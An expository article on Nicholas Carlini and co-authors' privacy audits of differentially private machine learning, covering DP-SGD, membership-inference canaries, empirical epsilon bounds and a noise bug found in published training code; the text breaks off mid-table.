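# Nicholas Carlini's work on auditing differentially private machine learning

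## How an attack can measure a privacy guarantee

Differential privacy (DP) is a mathematical guarantee that a computation on a set of records gives nearly the same results whether or not any one record is included. In machine learning, the computation is the training of a model, and each record is a training example, such as a photograph or a message. A proof limits how much the results can differ, and therefore how much an outsider can learn about that example from the model. Between 2021 and 2023, Nicholas Carlini, a security and machine learning researcher then at Google, worked with colleagues on three studies that tested this limit with experiments called privacy audits. They attacked the training process, counted how often the attack succeeded, and calculated the least that training must leak for the attack to succeed that often.

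Nasr, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Adversary Instantiation*, asked whether the standard private training method leaks as much as its proven limit allows, and how much the leakage depends on what the attacker can see and do. Tramèr, Terzis and colleagues (2022), in *Debugging Differential Privacy*, used an attack to look for mistakes in published code. Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023), in *Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning*, wanted a measurement that comes close to the proven limit on ordinary data and needs two training runs instead of the thousands that earlier audits needed.

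Carlini is not the first author of any of these papers. Milad Nasr is first author of the 2021 paper, and Carlini is last of five. The 2022 paper lists its six authors in reverse alphabetical order, according to a footnote, so Carlini's last place there doesn't indicate what he contributed. On the 2023 paper, Nasr is again first and Carlini is seventh of eight.

### What epsilon and delta allow

A training algorithm $M$ is $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-differentially private if, for every pair of datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one example and for every set $S$ of possible outcomes,

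$$\Pr[M(D)\in S]\;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in S]+\delta .$$

The probabilities come from the algorithm's own randomness, and the inequality must hold in both directions. Epsilon bounds the ratio of the two probabilities. Delta is a small additive allowance that can be treated as zero for now. Researchers usually set it well below one divided by the number of training examples.

At epsilon 1 the ratio is at most $e^1$, about 2.7. Someone who starts from even odds and guesses whether a given example was in the training data can then be right at most $e^{\varepsilon}/(1+e^{\varepsilon})$ of the time, or 73%. An epsilon of 8 guarantees hardly any privacy by itself, because it allows a ratio of up to 2,981 and correct guesses up to 99.97% of the time. An outcome that occurs in one of 10,000 training runs without the example could occur in almost three out of ten with it.

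Yet values of this size are common. In the practical guide *How to DP-fy ML* (2023), Ponomareva and colleagues class an epsilon of at most 1 as strong and one of at most 10 as reasonable, and describe the second as a widely used but unwritten goal. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025) keeps the same tiers for synthetic data. People who train models at such values often hope that the real leakage is far smaller than the proof allows, which an audit can test. Nasr and colleagues cite earlier work by Carlini and others suggesting that language models trained at an epsilon of 100,000 might be safe in practice.

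### Private training, step by step

Neural networks learn by stochastic gradient descent. The trainer takes a handful of examples, computes the gradient (the direction in parameter space that would most increase the model's error on them) and moves the parameters a little the other way. Nothing in this hides any one example. DP-SGD, the private version whose practicality Martin Abadi and colleagues showed in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (2016), changes what happens inside each step:

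1. The trainer samples a random batch $B$, which each example enters with a small probability $q$.
2. For each example in the batch separately, the trainer computes the gradient and clips it: if its length exceeds a fixed norm $C$, the trainer shortens it to $C$.
3. The trainer averages the clipped gradients and adds Gaussian noise, on a scale proportional to $C$.
4. The trainer updates the parameters with the noisy average.

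With parameters $\theta$, learning rate $\eta$, loss $\ell$ and noise level $\sigma$, one step is

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta-\eta\Big(\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2 I)+\frac1{|B|}\sum_{z\in B}\mathrm{clip}_C\big(\nabla_\theta \ell(\theta,z)\big)\Big),\qquad \mathrm{clip}_C(v)=v\cdot\min\Big\{1,\frac{C}{\lVert v\rVert}\Big\}.$$

Neither clipping nor noise guarantees privacy on its own. Without clipping, a single example's gradient could be large enough to stand out from any fixed amount of noise. Clipping sets a known limit on how much each example can contribute to an update, and noise scaled to that limit makes it hard to tell whether the example was included.

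One step therefore reveals little. But training uses the same example repeatedly, with fresh noise each time, so an observer who sees every update can average much of the noise away. The crudest way to account for this is to add up the epsilons from all the steps. For accurate neural networks, the sum is far above 10,000, which is too large to provide a meaningful privacy guarantee.

Better accounting exploits the fact that random noise seldom favours the attacker at every step. Kairouz, Oh and Viswanath (2013), in *The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy*, start from an older result of this kind: $k$ steps at $\varepsilon$ each cost at most

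$$k\varepsilon(e^{\varepsilon}-1)+\varepsilon\sqrt{2k\ln(1/\tilde\delta)}$$

in total, in exchange for an additional small delta, $\tilde\delta$. Take 10,000 steps at 0.01 each. Simple addition gives 100, while this bound, with $\tilde\delta=10^{-5}$, gives about 5.8. Kairouz and colleagues then found the exact worst case for steps of which one knows only the epsilon and delta. For DP-SGD, Abadi and colleagues built an "accountant" that uses the shape of the noise as well and tracks the cost as training proceeds. Their method and its successors prove values below 10 for the same runs that had seemed to cost more than 10,000.

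The algorithm had stayed the same while the proof of its privacy improved, and each improvement made models that people had already trained look more private. One could reasonably wonder how much more the proof could improve.

### The guessing game

An attack can measure a privacy guarantee because differential privacy limits how well anyone can do at a guessing game. Nasr and colleagues describe the game with three roles. A crafter prepares two datasets, $D$ and $D'$, which are identical except that $D'$ contains one more example, the canary. A trainer outside the attacker's control picks one of the two at random and trains on it. A distinguisher receives whatever the trainer releases and guesses which dataset the trainer used.

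The simplest distinguisher performs membership inference. It computes the finished model's loss on the canary and outputs "present" if the loss is below a threshold, because models tend to fit their training examples better than other examples. Stronger versions give the distinguisher more information or the crafter more freedom, and the 2021 audit compares six such combinations.

A single round shows only whether the distinguisher was right or wrong. After many rounds, each with a fresh training run, the auditor can compute the distinguisher's two error rates. The false positive rate (FP) is the share of runs without the canary in which the distinguisher outputs "present", and the false negative rate (FN) is the share of runs with the canary in which it outputs "absent".

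A proof covers every pair of neighbouring datasets and every possible distinguisher, including ones nobody has thought of, so the provable epsilon is an upper bound on leakage. An attack tests one pair with one distinguisher. If it succeeds more often than some epsilon permits, the training does not satisfy that epsilon. The largest epsilon the auditor can rule out this way is a lower bound, called the empirical epsilon. When the two bounds are close, the provable epsilon can hardly be lowered, and researchers call both the analysis and the audit tight.

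An attack may fail because the algorithm is very private or because the attack is poor, so a failed attack does not prove privacy. Tramèr and colleagues note that if their own canary had failed to refute the claimed guarantee, this would not have confirmed the model's privacy, because the guarantee concerns all canaries. Jagielski, Ullman and Oprea (2020), in *Auditing Differentially Private Machine Learning*, compare auditing to cryptanalysis, which informs the design of ciphers but never certifies one. They think it is hopeless to try to anticipate all future attacks.

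### From error rates to epsilon

The conversion takes two lines. Let $S$ be the set of outcomes on which the distinguisher answers "present". Such an outcome has probability $1-\mathrm{FN}$ when the canary is in the data and $\mathrm{FP}$ when it is not, so the definition of differential privacy gives $1-\mathrm{FN}\le e^{\varepsilon}\,\mathrm{FP}+\delta$. The outcomes on which it answers "absent" give the same inequality with the two rates exchanged. Hence

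$$\mathrm{FP}+e^{\varepsilon}\,\mathrm{FN}\ \ge\ 1-\delta,\qquad \mathrm{FN}+e^{\varepsilon}\,\mathrm{FP}\ \ge\ 1-\delta .$$

The two error rates cannot both be small, and a smaller epsilon restricts them further. Kairouz and colleagues proved that these limits, when they hold for all neighbouring datasets and all decision rules, are equivalent to $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-DP.

Readers who go to the 2021 paper will find both inequalities there with the sign reversed. It is a slip. A distinguisher that flips a coin has FP and FN of one half, which puts the left-hand sides at 1 or more, and a useless attack can hardly violate a privacy guarantee. The formula that Nasr and colleagues go on to use is the correct one, obtained by solving for epsilon:

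$$\varepsilon_{\text{empirical}}=\max\left\{\ln\frac{1-\delta-\mathrm{FP}}{\mathrm{FN}},\ \ln\frac{1-\delta-\mathrm{FN}}{\mathrm{FP}}\right\}.$$

The calculation needs the true error rates, but the auditor has only counts. In an extreme case given by Tramèr and colleagues, the distinguisher answers "present" exactly once in all its runs and happens to be right. The observed false positive rate is zero, so the second fraction has zero in its denominator and the empirical epsilon is infinite. Two more runs, with one false positive and one false negative, could overturn this result.

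Auditors therefore replace each observed error rate with the highest true rate consistent with the counts at a chosen confidence level. They usually compute this limit with the Clopper-Pearson interval, which uses the exact binomial distribution. Putting these higher rates into the formula gives a lower bound on epsilon that accounts for sampling error.

One of the 2021 results shows how much this matters. Nasr and colleagues trained models on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, with a provable epsilon of 4 and a delta of $10^{-5}$. The canary was an ordinary image drawn at random, and the distinguisher had access only to the finished model's loss. It had a true positive rate (one minus FN) of 0.017 and a false positive rate of 0.002. The raw ratio is 8.5, and its natural logarithm is about 2.1. Taken at face value, this would suggest that about half of the permitted leakage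 was real.

But over 1,000 runs with each dataset, those rates amount to 17 hits and 2 false alarms. At 95% confidence, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 0.0072 and the true hit rate as low as 0.0099. The ratio then shrinks to about 1.4 and its logarithm to roughly 0.3; the paper reports 0.31. The true leakage from this training could therefore lie anywhere between 0.31, the lower bound from the experiment, and 4, the upper bound from the proof.

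The number of runs also caps what an audit can find, however good the attack. Suppose the distinguisher never errs in 1,000 runs with the canary and 1,000 without. If its true error rate were $p$, the chance of a clean record on one side would be $(1-p)^{1000}$, and this does not fall to 2.5% until $p$ reaches about 0.0037. (A 95% interval leaves 2.5% for each tail.) The auditor thus cannot exclude an error rate of 0.0037 on either side, and

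$$\ln\frac{1-0.0037}{0.0037}\approx 5.60 .$$

A model trained with no privacy protection would get the same 5.60. By the same arithmetic, certifying an epsilon of 8 would take about 11,000 flawless runs on each dataset. Nasr and colleagues stopped at 1,000 because the membership inference experiments alone took 3,000 GPU hours.

An auditor can also get the statistics wrong by trying several thresholds for the distinguisher and reporting the one that gives the highest epsilon. Dorseuil, Annamalai and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Estimation of Differential Privacy under Selection Bias*, point out that this fits the threshold to the noise in the counts and inflates the lower bound. When they recomputed earlier audits, the uncorrected bounds exceeded the provable epsilon up to four times more often than the stated confidence allows. An auditor can avoid the problem by choosing the threshold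 on separate runs and then discarding those runs.

### Measurements before 2021

Jayaraman and Evans used this approach before Carlini and his co-authors did. In *Evaluating Differentially Private Machine Learning in Practice* (2019), they trained logistic regression models and small neural networks at epsilons from 0.01 to 1,000 and ran existing membership inference attacks on them. They measured leakage as an attack's advantage, which is its true positive rate minus its false positive rate, and found what they called a "huge gap" between the leakage the guarantee allows and the leakage the attacks achieved. For logistic regression on CIFAR-100, a harder dataset than CIFAR-10, one attack's advantage was only about 0.08 even at epsilon 1,000, where the guarantee rules out practically nothing.

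The same kind of model leaked little even without any noise, so Jayaraman and Evans did not treat this result as evidence that the noise in private training protected the data. They acknowledged that much stronger attacks might exist.

Jagielski and colleagues built an attack that uses poisoned examples as canaries instead of ordinary ones. Existing poisoning attacks rely on examples with very long gradients, which clipping shortens. The new attack places the poisoned example along the direction in which the ordinary data vary least, so that even a short gradient has a noticeable effect on the model. They inserted up to eight copies of the example and divided the resulting epsilon by the number of copies, because a guarantee for one example weakens in proportion to the number of examples it has to cover.

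For a two-layer network trained on shopping records with a provable epsilon of 4, the poisoning attack demonstrated an epsilon of 0.46, and membership inference demonstrated 0.04. Across the experiments, the empirical epsilon was usually within about a factor of ten of the provable one. Here too, the epsilon an attack could demonstrate had a ceiling, which was 4.54 with 500 runs at 99% confidence. The poisoning attack reached this ceiling once the auditors switched off the noise and fixed the model's starting parameters.

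By then, better proofs had cut the provable epsilon of DP-SGD by a factor of more than 1,000 compared with simply adding up the privacy loss of each step, and Jagielski and colleagues concluded that no further improvement of that size was possible. The remaining tenfold gap between the proven epsilon and the one their attack measured could come from a loose proof or a weak attack. Their attack used only the finished model, whereas the proof allows for an attacker who sees every update.

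## The 2021 audit: six attackers against the same training method

Nasr and colleagues tested whether the explanation was a loose proof or a weak attack. They gave the attacker more power in steps, until it had everything the proof allows. If the strongest attacker still fell far short of the provable epsilon, the proof would probably be loose. Reaching that epsilon would show that the proof was tight, and the results for weaker attackers would then suggest which powers matter.

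The proof for DP-SGD assumes conditions that favour the attacker. It covers every dataset, including ones that nobody would train on, because differential privacy requires this. It also assumes that the attacker can see the model after every training step, although most organisations release only the finished model, and that the attacker can insert a gradient directly, although people normally contribute data such as photographs or messages. Theorists would like to drop these last two assumptions, but in 2021 they did not know how to do so for neural networks.

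### Carlini's earlier optimism

Many researchers suspected that real leakage was far below the proven limit, and Carlini had helped make that case. In *The Secret Sharer*, Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018) trained a small language model on financial news plus one canary, a sentence containing a random number. They then measured the canary's "exposure", which expresses in powers of two how much the model helps someone guess the number. A fully memorised nine-digit number scores about 30.

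Ordinary training gave an exposure of 31. With private training, exposure stayed between 1.1 and 3.2 at every finite epsilon Carlini and colleagues tried, from 0.65 up to one billion. None of these models had an epsilon of 100,000, a figure that comes from Nasr and colleagues' later description of the work. A little clipping and noise seemed to prevent memorisation even where the guarantee was meaningless. The best private model's test loss was only about 10% higher than the ordinary model's. Carlini and colleagues also noted that better proofs kept lowering the epsilon of unchanged algorithms, which suggested that the proven values were still too high.

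But they had tested one kind of canary, and their attack used only the model's outputs. A stronger attacker might have found much more.

### Attackers who insert examples

The 2021 audit used three datasets, MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (photographs) and Purchase (the shopping records of 18,000 customers). Nasr and colleagues trained small networks on each at provable epsilons of 1, 2, 4 and 10, with delta at $10^{-5}$. Most experiments had 1,000 trials. Testing every combination of attacker powers would have been impractical, so they tested six.

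| Attacker | What the attacker sees | What the attacker inserts | Other training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query access | Outputs of the finished model | A random example | Ordinary |
| Crafted example | The finished model | An example designed to stand out | Ordinary |
| Intermediate models | The model after every step | The same kind of crafted example | Ordinary |
| Fresh examples | The model after every step | A new crafted example at each step | Ordinary |
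| Gradient | The model after every step | A gradient | Ordinary |
| Dataset | The model after every step | A gradient | Chosen by the attacker |

The query attacker demonstrated an epsilon of only 0.31 on CIFAR-10, where the provable epsilon was 4. On MNIST this attacker did no better than chance, perhaps because handwritten digits look so alike that adding one more hardly changes the model.

To make a better canary, the attacker trains several "shadow" models on similar data with the trainer's own settings, then repeatedly adjusts an ordinary example to raise their average loss. The resulting canary should have a high loss on a model that has never seen it and a noticeably lower loss on one that trained on it. These canaries raised the empirical epsilon on all three datasets to within roughly a factor of ten of the provable one. Jagielski and colleagues had found a similarly sized gap with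 their own poisoned examples.

The next attacker receives the model after every training step and computes the canary's loss on each one. The distinguisher uses either the average or the maximum of these losses, whichever works better. The extra access helped only slightly. On Purchase at epsilon 2, the attack demonstrated an epsilon of 0.25. Nasr and colleagues concluded that the finished model leaks almost as much as the whole sequence. The distinguisher could also explain the small gain, since reducing thousands of models to a single average or maximum discards most of the information in them.

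Their next experiment supports that suspicion. The distinguisher still tests one fixed query example, which never enters the training data. But the attacker now responds to each intermediate model by designing a new example to insert at the next step, so that training on it will shift the model's loss on the query example as far as possible. This requires differentiating through the training step. On Purchase at epsilon 2, the empirical epsilon rose from 0.25 to 0.37, so the intermediate models were of some use, at least to an attacker who could respond to them.

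### Attackers who insert gradients

In federated learning, participants compute updates on their own devices and send them to a central server. A malicious participant can send any gradient and see each new version of the model. The gradient attacker has the same abilities and uses them to insert a watermark into parameters that training barely changes.

The attacker watches the first steps and selects the $2n$ parameters that have moved least. The canary gradient assigns them $+C/\sqrt{2n}$ and $-C/\sqrt{2n}$ in alternation and is zero everywhere else. Its length is exactly the clipping norm $C$, so clipping leaves it unchanged. To look for the watermark, the distinguisher adds up the changes in these parameters, using the watermark's signs, and divides by $\sqrt{2n}$. If no other example affects these parameters, the result $d$ at each step, after adjusting for learning rate and batch size,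 follows

$$d\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2)\ \text{ without the canary},\qquad d\sim\mathcal N(C,\sigma^2)\ \text{ with the canary in the batch},$$

where $\sigma$ is the noise in each parameter on the scale of the summed gradients. However large the network, the attacker only has to tell apart two bell curves at each step, and this is the problem that the proof analyses. The distinguisher combines the evidence from all the steps by multiplying likelihoods.

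This attack consistently did better than the earlier ones. At a provable epsilon of 1, it demonstrated an epsilon of 0.3. Nasr and colleagues call this "almost tight", which seems generous because 0.3 is less than a third of the limit, and the gap widened at larger epsilons. One reason for the gap is that real training examples slightly affect the selected parameters, and this variation helps hide the watermark.

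The dataset attacker removes that variation. This attacker fills the training set with random inputs and labels each with whatever the untrained network already predicts, so the network has nothing to learn from them. Noise would soon change the parameters, and the labels would no longer match the network's predictions, so the attacker also sets the learning rate to zero. The guarantee still applies because it holds for any training settings, even those that prevent learning. Since the model never changes, the distinguisher must be reading the noisy gradients, which the proof also treats as public.

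When the provable epsilon was 4, this last attacker demonstrated an epsilon of 3.6. Nasr and colleagues ran the attack a million times, presumably because each run takes little compute when the model is frozen.

They also tried four noise levels in each experiment and reported the one with the highest empirical epsilon. Picking the highest of several noisy measurements inflates a lower bound, as picking the best threshold does, so the smaller differences between attackers deserve some caution.

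The paper is inconsistent about how much the chosen dataset matters. Its discussion of the results calls the improvement over the gradient attack significant, and suggests that a proof could give much better guarantees if it captured the variation in typical data. But its conclusion calls the dataset attack "only marginally more effective" and says that assuming natural data is unlikely to help theorists. The experiments can't show which is right, because the gradient attack had only 1,000 runs, a thousandth as many as the dataset attack. Even a perfect distinguisher makes many errors at epsilon 4, and 1,000 runs are too few to estimate its error rates precisely. Later evidence favours the paper's conclusion, since the 2023 audit came close to the provable epsilon on ordinary datasets.

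### What a tight worst case rules out

An attack has already demonstrated an epsilon of 3.6 against the training with a provable epsilon of 4. Barring a statistical fluke, a proof that this training satisfies an epsilon of 3 would have to be wrong or exclude the dataset attacker by some new assumption. Nasr and colleagues therefore declared the era of "free privacy" over. Researchers could no longer expect better analysis alone to lower the epsilon of an existing model by much, and would have to change the algorithm or assume a weaker attacker.

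This was partly expected. Nasr and colleagues acknowledge that theorists already had tight analyses of Gaussian noise, random batches and repeated steps. The strongest attack was partly a check on the audit itself. If it had fallen far short of a theoretically reachable limit, the low numbers from the weaker attackers would have meant little.

The paper also rejects the practice of training with a huge epsilon and hoping that the model will leak little. It quotes *The Secret Sharer*, which Carlini had co-written, and states, "Our work refutes these claims in general." The audit showed that low leakage under one attack is a poor reason to dismiss the proven limit, particularly in federated learning, where participants have the gradient attacker's powers. It did not show that the models from 2018 leaked anything, because it included no language models and no epsilon above 10.

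Attackers who could insert only examples stayed far below the limit on every dataset, so the audit did not show that an ordinary release leaks close to it. Nasr and colleagues thought that better attacks might narrow this gap but were unlikely to close it. They recommended that theorists look for proofs that assume the attacker can't insert gradients.

### When the attacker sees only the finished model

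Hiding the intermediate models is easy, and theorists had already proved that it helps protect privacy for convex problems, where the loss has no separate minima. Noise from later training steps gradually masks the effect of earlier ones. Training a neural network is not a convex problem, so Cebere, Bellet and Papernot (2024), in *Tighter Privacy Auditing of DP-SGD in the Hidden State Threat Model*, tested whether neural networks get the same protection.

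Their attacker must choose all the canary gradients before training begins. Each has the maximum length $C$ and is nonzero for only one parameter. After training, the distinguisher checks how far this parameter has moved from its starting value. In a large network, an ordinary example has a tiny effect on any single parameter, so the canary stands out. When the trainer used the canary at each of 250 steps, the empirical epsilon matched the provable one for networks trained on CIFAR-10. Hiding the intermediate models therefore gives no extra protection to an example that the trainer uses at every step.

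Most training uses each example only occasionally. When Cebere and colleagues inserted the canary at every fifth or every twenty-fifth step, the attack fell short of the provable epsilon. Noise builds up between insertions, and the proof does not count this noise as added privacy. To test whether a better attack could overcome this, they studied a one-parameter model in which the canary appears only at the first step and the attacker designs the loss so that later gradients preserve the canary's effect. With batches that were large relative to the noise, all the provable leakage remained at the end of training, and Annamalai independently found the same result. With small batches, some of the leakage disappeared, but never all of it.

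So a better proof for finished models may be possible when batches are small. Cebere and colleagues doubt that a real example could steer later gradients the way their artificial loss does.

These attackers still insert gradients. Annamalai and De Cristofaro (2024), in *Nearly Tight Black-Box Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning*, instead asked how much an attacker could learn by inserting one example and seeing only the finished model. They also let this attacker choose the model's starting parameters, which the proof allows. An attacker could plausibly have this power, because many people start from a model that someone else has trained on public data.

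The attacker first trains the model without privacy on data similar to the private data. The model then already fits ordinary examples well, so their gradients are small and do less to hide the effect of the canary, a blank image. On MNIST, five passes of this pretraining cut the average size of the clipped gradients at the first private step from 1.00 to 0.51. The empirical epsilon rose from 3.41 to 6.48, compared with a provable epsilon of 10.

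| Training data, at provable epsilon 10 | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| All private data, ordinary starting parameters | 3.41 | 0.69 |
| All private data, chosen starting parameters | 6.48 | 4.96 |
| 1,000 records, chosen starting parameters | 7.21 | 6.95 |

These are averages over five audits of 200 models each. At epsilon 1 the audits found almost nothing, probably because 200 models are too few. In 2026, Dorseuil and colleagues corrected for threshold selection, which lowers the CIFAR-10 bound by 12% at epsilon 10 and by 74% at epsilon 1.

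Annamalai and De Cristofaro also trained with the whole dataset in every batch, so the canary was used in every step. Cebere and colleagues found that hiding the intermediate models doesn't improve privacy in this situation. It remains open whether an attacker who inserts an example can get as close to the limit with random batches, which most private training uses.

An attacker gains little from choosing the starting parameters when only the last layer of a pretrained network is retrained privately, which is a common practice. Annamalai and De Cristofaro tested this on a network pretrained on public images. At a provable epsilon of 10, they measured 9.33 with chosen starting parameters for the last layer and 9.19 with ordinary ones. (Their introduction gives 8.30 and 7.69 for what appears to be the same experiment.) By either pair of figures, an attacker who could only insert an example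 came much closer to the limit than the example-inserting attackers of 2021 had.

### A filter that removes the canaries

Modi, Balaji and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD*, tried to reduce the leakage such attackers can measure while keeping the privacy proof as strong. After each pass through the data, their filter scores every example, usually by the largest entry in its gradient, and permanently drops the highest scorers in each class. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, it dropped five examples per class after each pass, removing 8 to 10% of the data by the end of training.

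Removing the highest-scoring examples leaves the provable epsilon unchanged, although removing data in response to the data could easily ruin a privacy guarantee. The guarantee holds because each score depends only on the example itself and on the current model, which DP-SGD has already made private. Suppose two datasets differ by one example, with scores of 5, 3, 2 and 9, 5, 3, 2. Dropping the highest score from each leaves 3, 2 and 5, 3, 2, which still differ by one example, so the usual proof applies to the next step.

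With the filter, the measured epsilon fell to about zero in most tests. At a provable epsilon of 10, for example, the poisoned canaries of Jagielski and colleagues gave a measured epsilon of 3.46 on MNIST and 2.93 on CIFAR-10 without the filter, and zero on both with it. Some leakage remained in other tests. For a mislabelled MNIST image, the measured epsilon fell from 2.45 to 0.69. In three settings it rose slightly, perhaps by chance. Accuracy fell by at most 1.5 percentage points in 24 of 25 settings, and by 4.6 points in the other, Purchase at epsilon 10.

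Modi and colleagues conclude that either the filtered training leaks less than the proof allows, or current audits have a "blind spot". Both seem plausible. If the filter drops a canary early, the many noisy steps that follow can weaken its influence on the model. But existing audits are poorly suited to testing the filter, because they rely on canaries that stand out, which are the examples it removes. Modi and colleagues tried to design a canary that would avoid removal. Their best attempt was removed at about the seventeenth of 100 passes instead of the sixth, and the audit still measured zero. Failure by the filter's own designers is weak evidence that nobody else will succeed.

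Attackers who insert gradients can already defeat the filter. Modi and colleagues inserted 500 canary gradients pointing one way and 600 slightly smaller ones pointing the other way, so that the two groups cancelled out. The filter removed the 500, leaving nothing to cancel the other 600. The measured epsilon for the whole group of canaries rose from 4.43 to 27.26. This does not contradict the provable limit of 10, which applies to one example at a time. They failed to produce the same effect with actual examples because they could not control the size of the examples' gradients throughout training.

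## The 2022 audit: a fault in published private training code

The 2021 audit assumed that the proof was correct and that the code matched it. Tramèr and colleagues tested those assumptions. If an attack shows more leakage than a training method's inventors say is possible, either their proof or their code must be wrong.

Stevens, Ngong and colleagues presented the method, together with their code, on 11 February 2022 in *Backpropagation Clipping for Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*. Tramèr and colleagues tested the method and posted their refutation less than two weeks later, on 24 February.

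### Backpropagation Clipping

While DP-SGD clips each example's whole gradient, Backpropagation Clipping clips two vectors that ordinary software already computes for each example at each layer of the network. On the forward pass, the method limits the length of the layer's input vector to $C_1$. On the backward pass, the layer receives an error signal, which describes how the loss would change if the layer's outputs changed, and the method limits its length to $C_2$. In a fully connected layer, an example's gradient is the product of these two vectors, so its length can't exceed $C_1C_2$. (Convolutional layers need a different way of measuring length.) The trainer then adds Gaussian noise in proportion to this limit.

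Stevens and colleagues reported 98.7% accuracy on MNIST at an epsilon of 0.07. The best earlier version of DP-SGD they knew of had reached 98.1% at an epsilon of 2.93, a much weaker privacy guarantee. When Tramèr and colleagues ran the released code with its most accurate settings, they got 98.9% at a claimed epsilon of 0.21 and a delta of $10^{-5}$.

Stevens and colleagues had also trained with clipping but no noise, and accuracy was again 98.9%. In hindsight this was a warning sign, because the noise that was supposed to hide each example apparently did not reduce accuracy at all. They credited the aggressive clipping, since their best MNIST settings limited each example's contribution to 0.01, roughly a hundredth of the usual value, and the method therefore needed much less noise. But clipping also shortens the gradients that the model learns from, so it doesn't by itself make the noise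 less harmful to accuracy.

### Finding the leak

Tramèr and colleagues treated the code as a black box that takes in a dataset and returns a model. Their distinguisher looked only at the finished model's loss on the canary. They proceeded as follows:

1. They gave wrong labels to the first 25 images of the MNIST test set and trained 1,000 models with each image, plus 1,000 models with none of them. They kept the image that gave the highest empirical epsilon.
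2. They drew a checkerboard pattern in the corner of this image, hoping to make it easier to detect.
3. They trained another 2,000 models, half of them with the canary, and tried every possible loss threshold. The best was 2.64.
4. They discarded all of these models, then trained 100,000 new ones on MNIST and 100,000 on MNIST plus the canary.

Tramèr and colleagues discarded the models they had used to choose the image and the threshold, so that choice could not inflate the result. They admit that they had no theoretical reason for their choice of canary, but a single counterexample refutes the guarantee.

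The loss fell below 2.64 in 4,922 of the models trained with the canary and in 174 of those trained without it. An epsilon of 0.21 allows a ratio of only 1.23, so 174 false positives should have come with at most about 216 true positives. To allow for sampling error, Tramèr and colleagues computed Clopper-Pearson bounds with a combined chance of error below $10^{-10}$. These put the true positive rate at no less than 4,491 per 100,000 and the false positive rate at no more than 274 per 100,000. Hence

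$$\varepsilon\ \ge\ \ln\frac{0.04491-0.00001}{0.00274}\ >\ 2.79,$$

which is more than ten times the claimed value.

By most standards this was a poor attack. It missed 95% of the canaries and guessed correctly in only 52.4% of the 200,000 runs. An epsilon of 0.21 permits up to 55% accuracy, so an auditor who looked only at overall accuracy would not have noticed the violation. It shows up in the rare models with a loss below 2.64, which were 28 times as common with the canary as without it.

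The audit used far more models than it needed to reject the claimed epsilon. According to Tramèr and colleagues, 1,000 would have been enough at 99% confidence, and training them would have taken about eight hours on one GPU. They trained the rest to show that the true epsilon exceeded the claimed value tenfold, and to get a nicer-looking figure. The training data were the ordinary MNIST digits and one odd image, rather than a contrived dataset like the one used in the strongest attack of 2021.

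### A missing factor of 4,096

The proof behind Backpropagation Clipping was not the problem. The noise has to match the most that one example can change a layer's gradient, and the code got this number wrong. Write $g_i$ for one example's gradient at a layer, $|B|$ for the batch size, and "clip" for the clipping of both the input and the error signal. The code set the noise as though it clipped first and averaged afterwards:

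$$\frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{i\in B}\mathrm{clip}(g_i),\qquad\text{where one example contributes at most }\frac{C_1C_2}{|B|}.$$

But the standard loss function averages over the batch before the backward pass begins. Each error signal has therefore already shrunk by a factor of $|B|$ when the code clips it. What the code really computed was

$$\sum_{i\in B}\mathrm{clip}\!\left(\frac{g_i}{|B|}\right),\qquad\text{where one example contributes at most }C_1C_2.$$

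The code divided by the batch size twice, once in the loss and again when it set the noise. The batches had 4,096 examples, so the noise was 4,096 times too small.

The attack revealed only a small part of the error. In the accounting that Stevens and colleagues used, the main measure of privacy loss grows with the square of any shortfall in the noise. Redoing the calculation with the noise that the code actually added raises epsilon from 0.21 to more than 10,000. If they had claimed an epsilon of 3 for the same training runs, this audit would have found nothing wrong, so a clean audit does not prove that training is private.

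Tramèr and colleagues also propose a check that takes much less computation and needs no attack. If one example can change the batch gradient $g$ by at most $s$, then by the triangle inequality a batch of $|B|$ examples cannot produce a gradient longer than $|B|\cdot s$. With the released code's value of $s$ and the MNIST settings, a layer's gradient for a whole batch should never be longer than 0.01, but the actual gradients were. With the correct $s$, the limit is about 41, and the code passes. A developer could run this check on a single batch, though passing it doesn't prove that the noise is right.

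The inventors of the method accepted the finding and said they would increase the noise to match their theory. Tramèr and colleagues report that the larger noise "significantly" reduces accuracy, but they don't give a figure. At least part of the apparent advance had come from the missing noise. Tramèr and colleagues also praise Stevens and colleagues for releasing their code, which made the fault much easier to find.

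Mistakes like this are common. Tramèr and colleagues knew of two very similar ones, including an issue Tramèr had raised in 2020 about TensorFlow Privacy, Google's library for private training. An appendix to *DP-MAC* (2019), a paper on another private training method, corrects a gradient computation that had removed up to 99% of the effective noise. In *Privacy Audit as Bits Transmission* (2025), Xiang, Wang and Wang tested audits that need only one training run on code that divides by the batch size before clipping. Their own audit caught the fault at every claimed epsilon they tried. An earlier one-run method caught it only when the claimed epsilon was small, because a larger epsilon permits more privacy loss and so makes a fault harder to detect. The 2023 audit also includes a test on deliberately planted faults.

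### Checking code from the inside

An attack on the finished model can show that something is wrong, but not where. Cebere, Erb and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice*, look partly inside the program instead. Private software has a few operations that add noise to private data, and a lot of other code that should depend only on the noisy results. Their tool, Re:cord-play, runs the program on one dataset and records the inputs and outputs of each noise-adding operation. It then reruns the program on a neighbouring dataset with the same random numbers, but makes each of these operations return its recorded output.

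The tool then compares the two runs in two ways. First, it checks that everything outside the noise-adding operations is identical, since any difference means that private data have leaked into code that should never have access to them. Second, it checks that the inputs to each noise-adding operation differ by no more than the program has declared. In one demonstration, a program doubles a count of records before adding noise, yet declares that one record can change the result by only 1. With three records and then four, the inputs are 6 and 8, so the tool reports an error. The second check should also expose the fault in Backpropagation Clipping after two runs, if the extra example contributes more than the tiny limit set in the code.

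All this assumes that the noise-adding operations work correctly. When a developer doesn't trust one of them, an extended version of the tool runs that operation many times on the two recorded inputs and estimates how well a classifier can tell the outputs apart. This takes much less computation than repeating the whole program. To use the tool, developers must mark the noise-adding operations by hand and ensure that the program's random numbers are reproducible.

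Cebere and colleagues tested 12 open-source libraries and found faults in eight, including these:

| Library | Fault |
|---|---|
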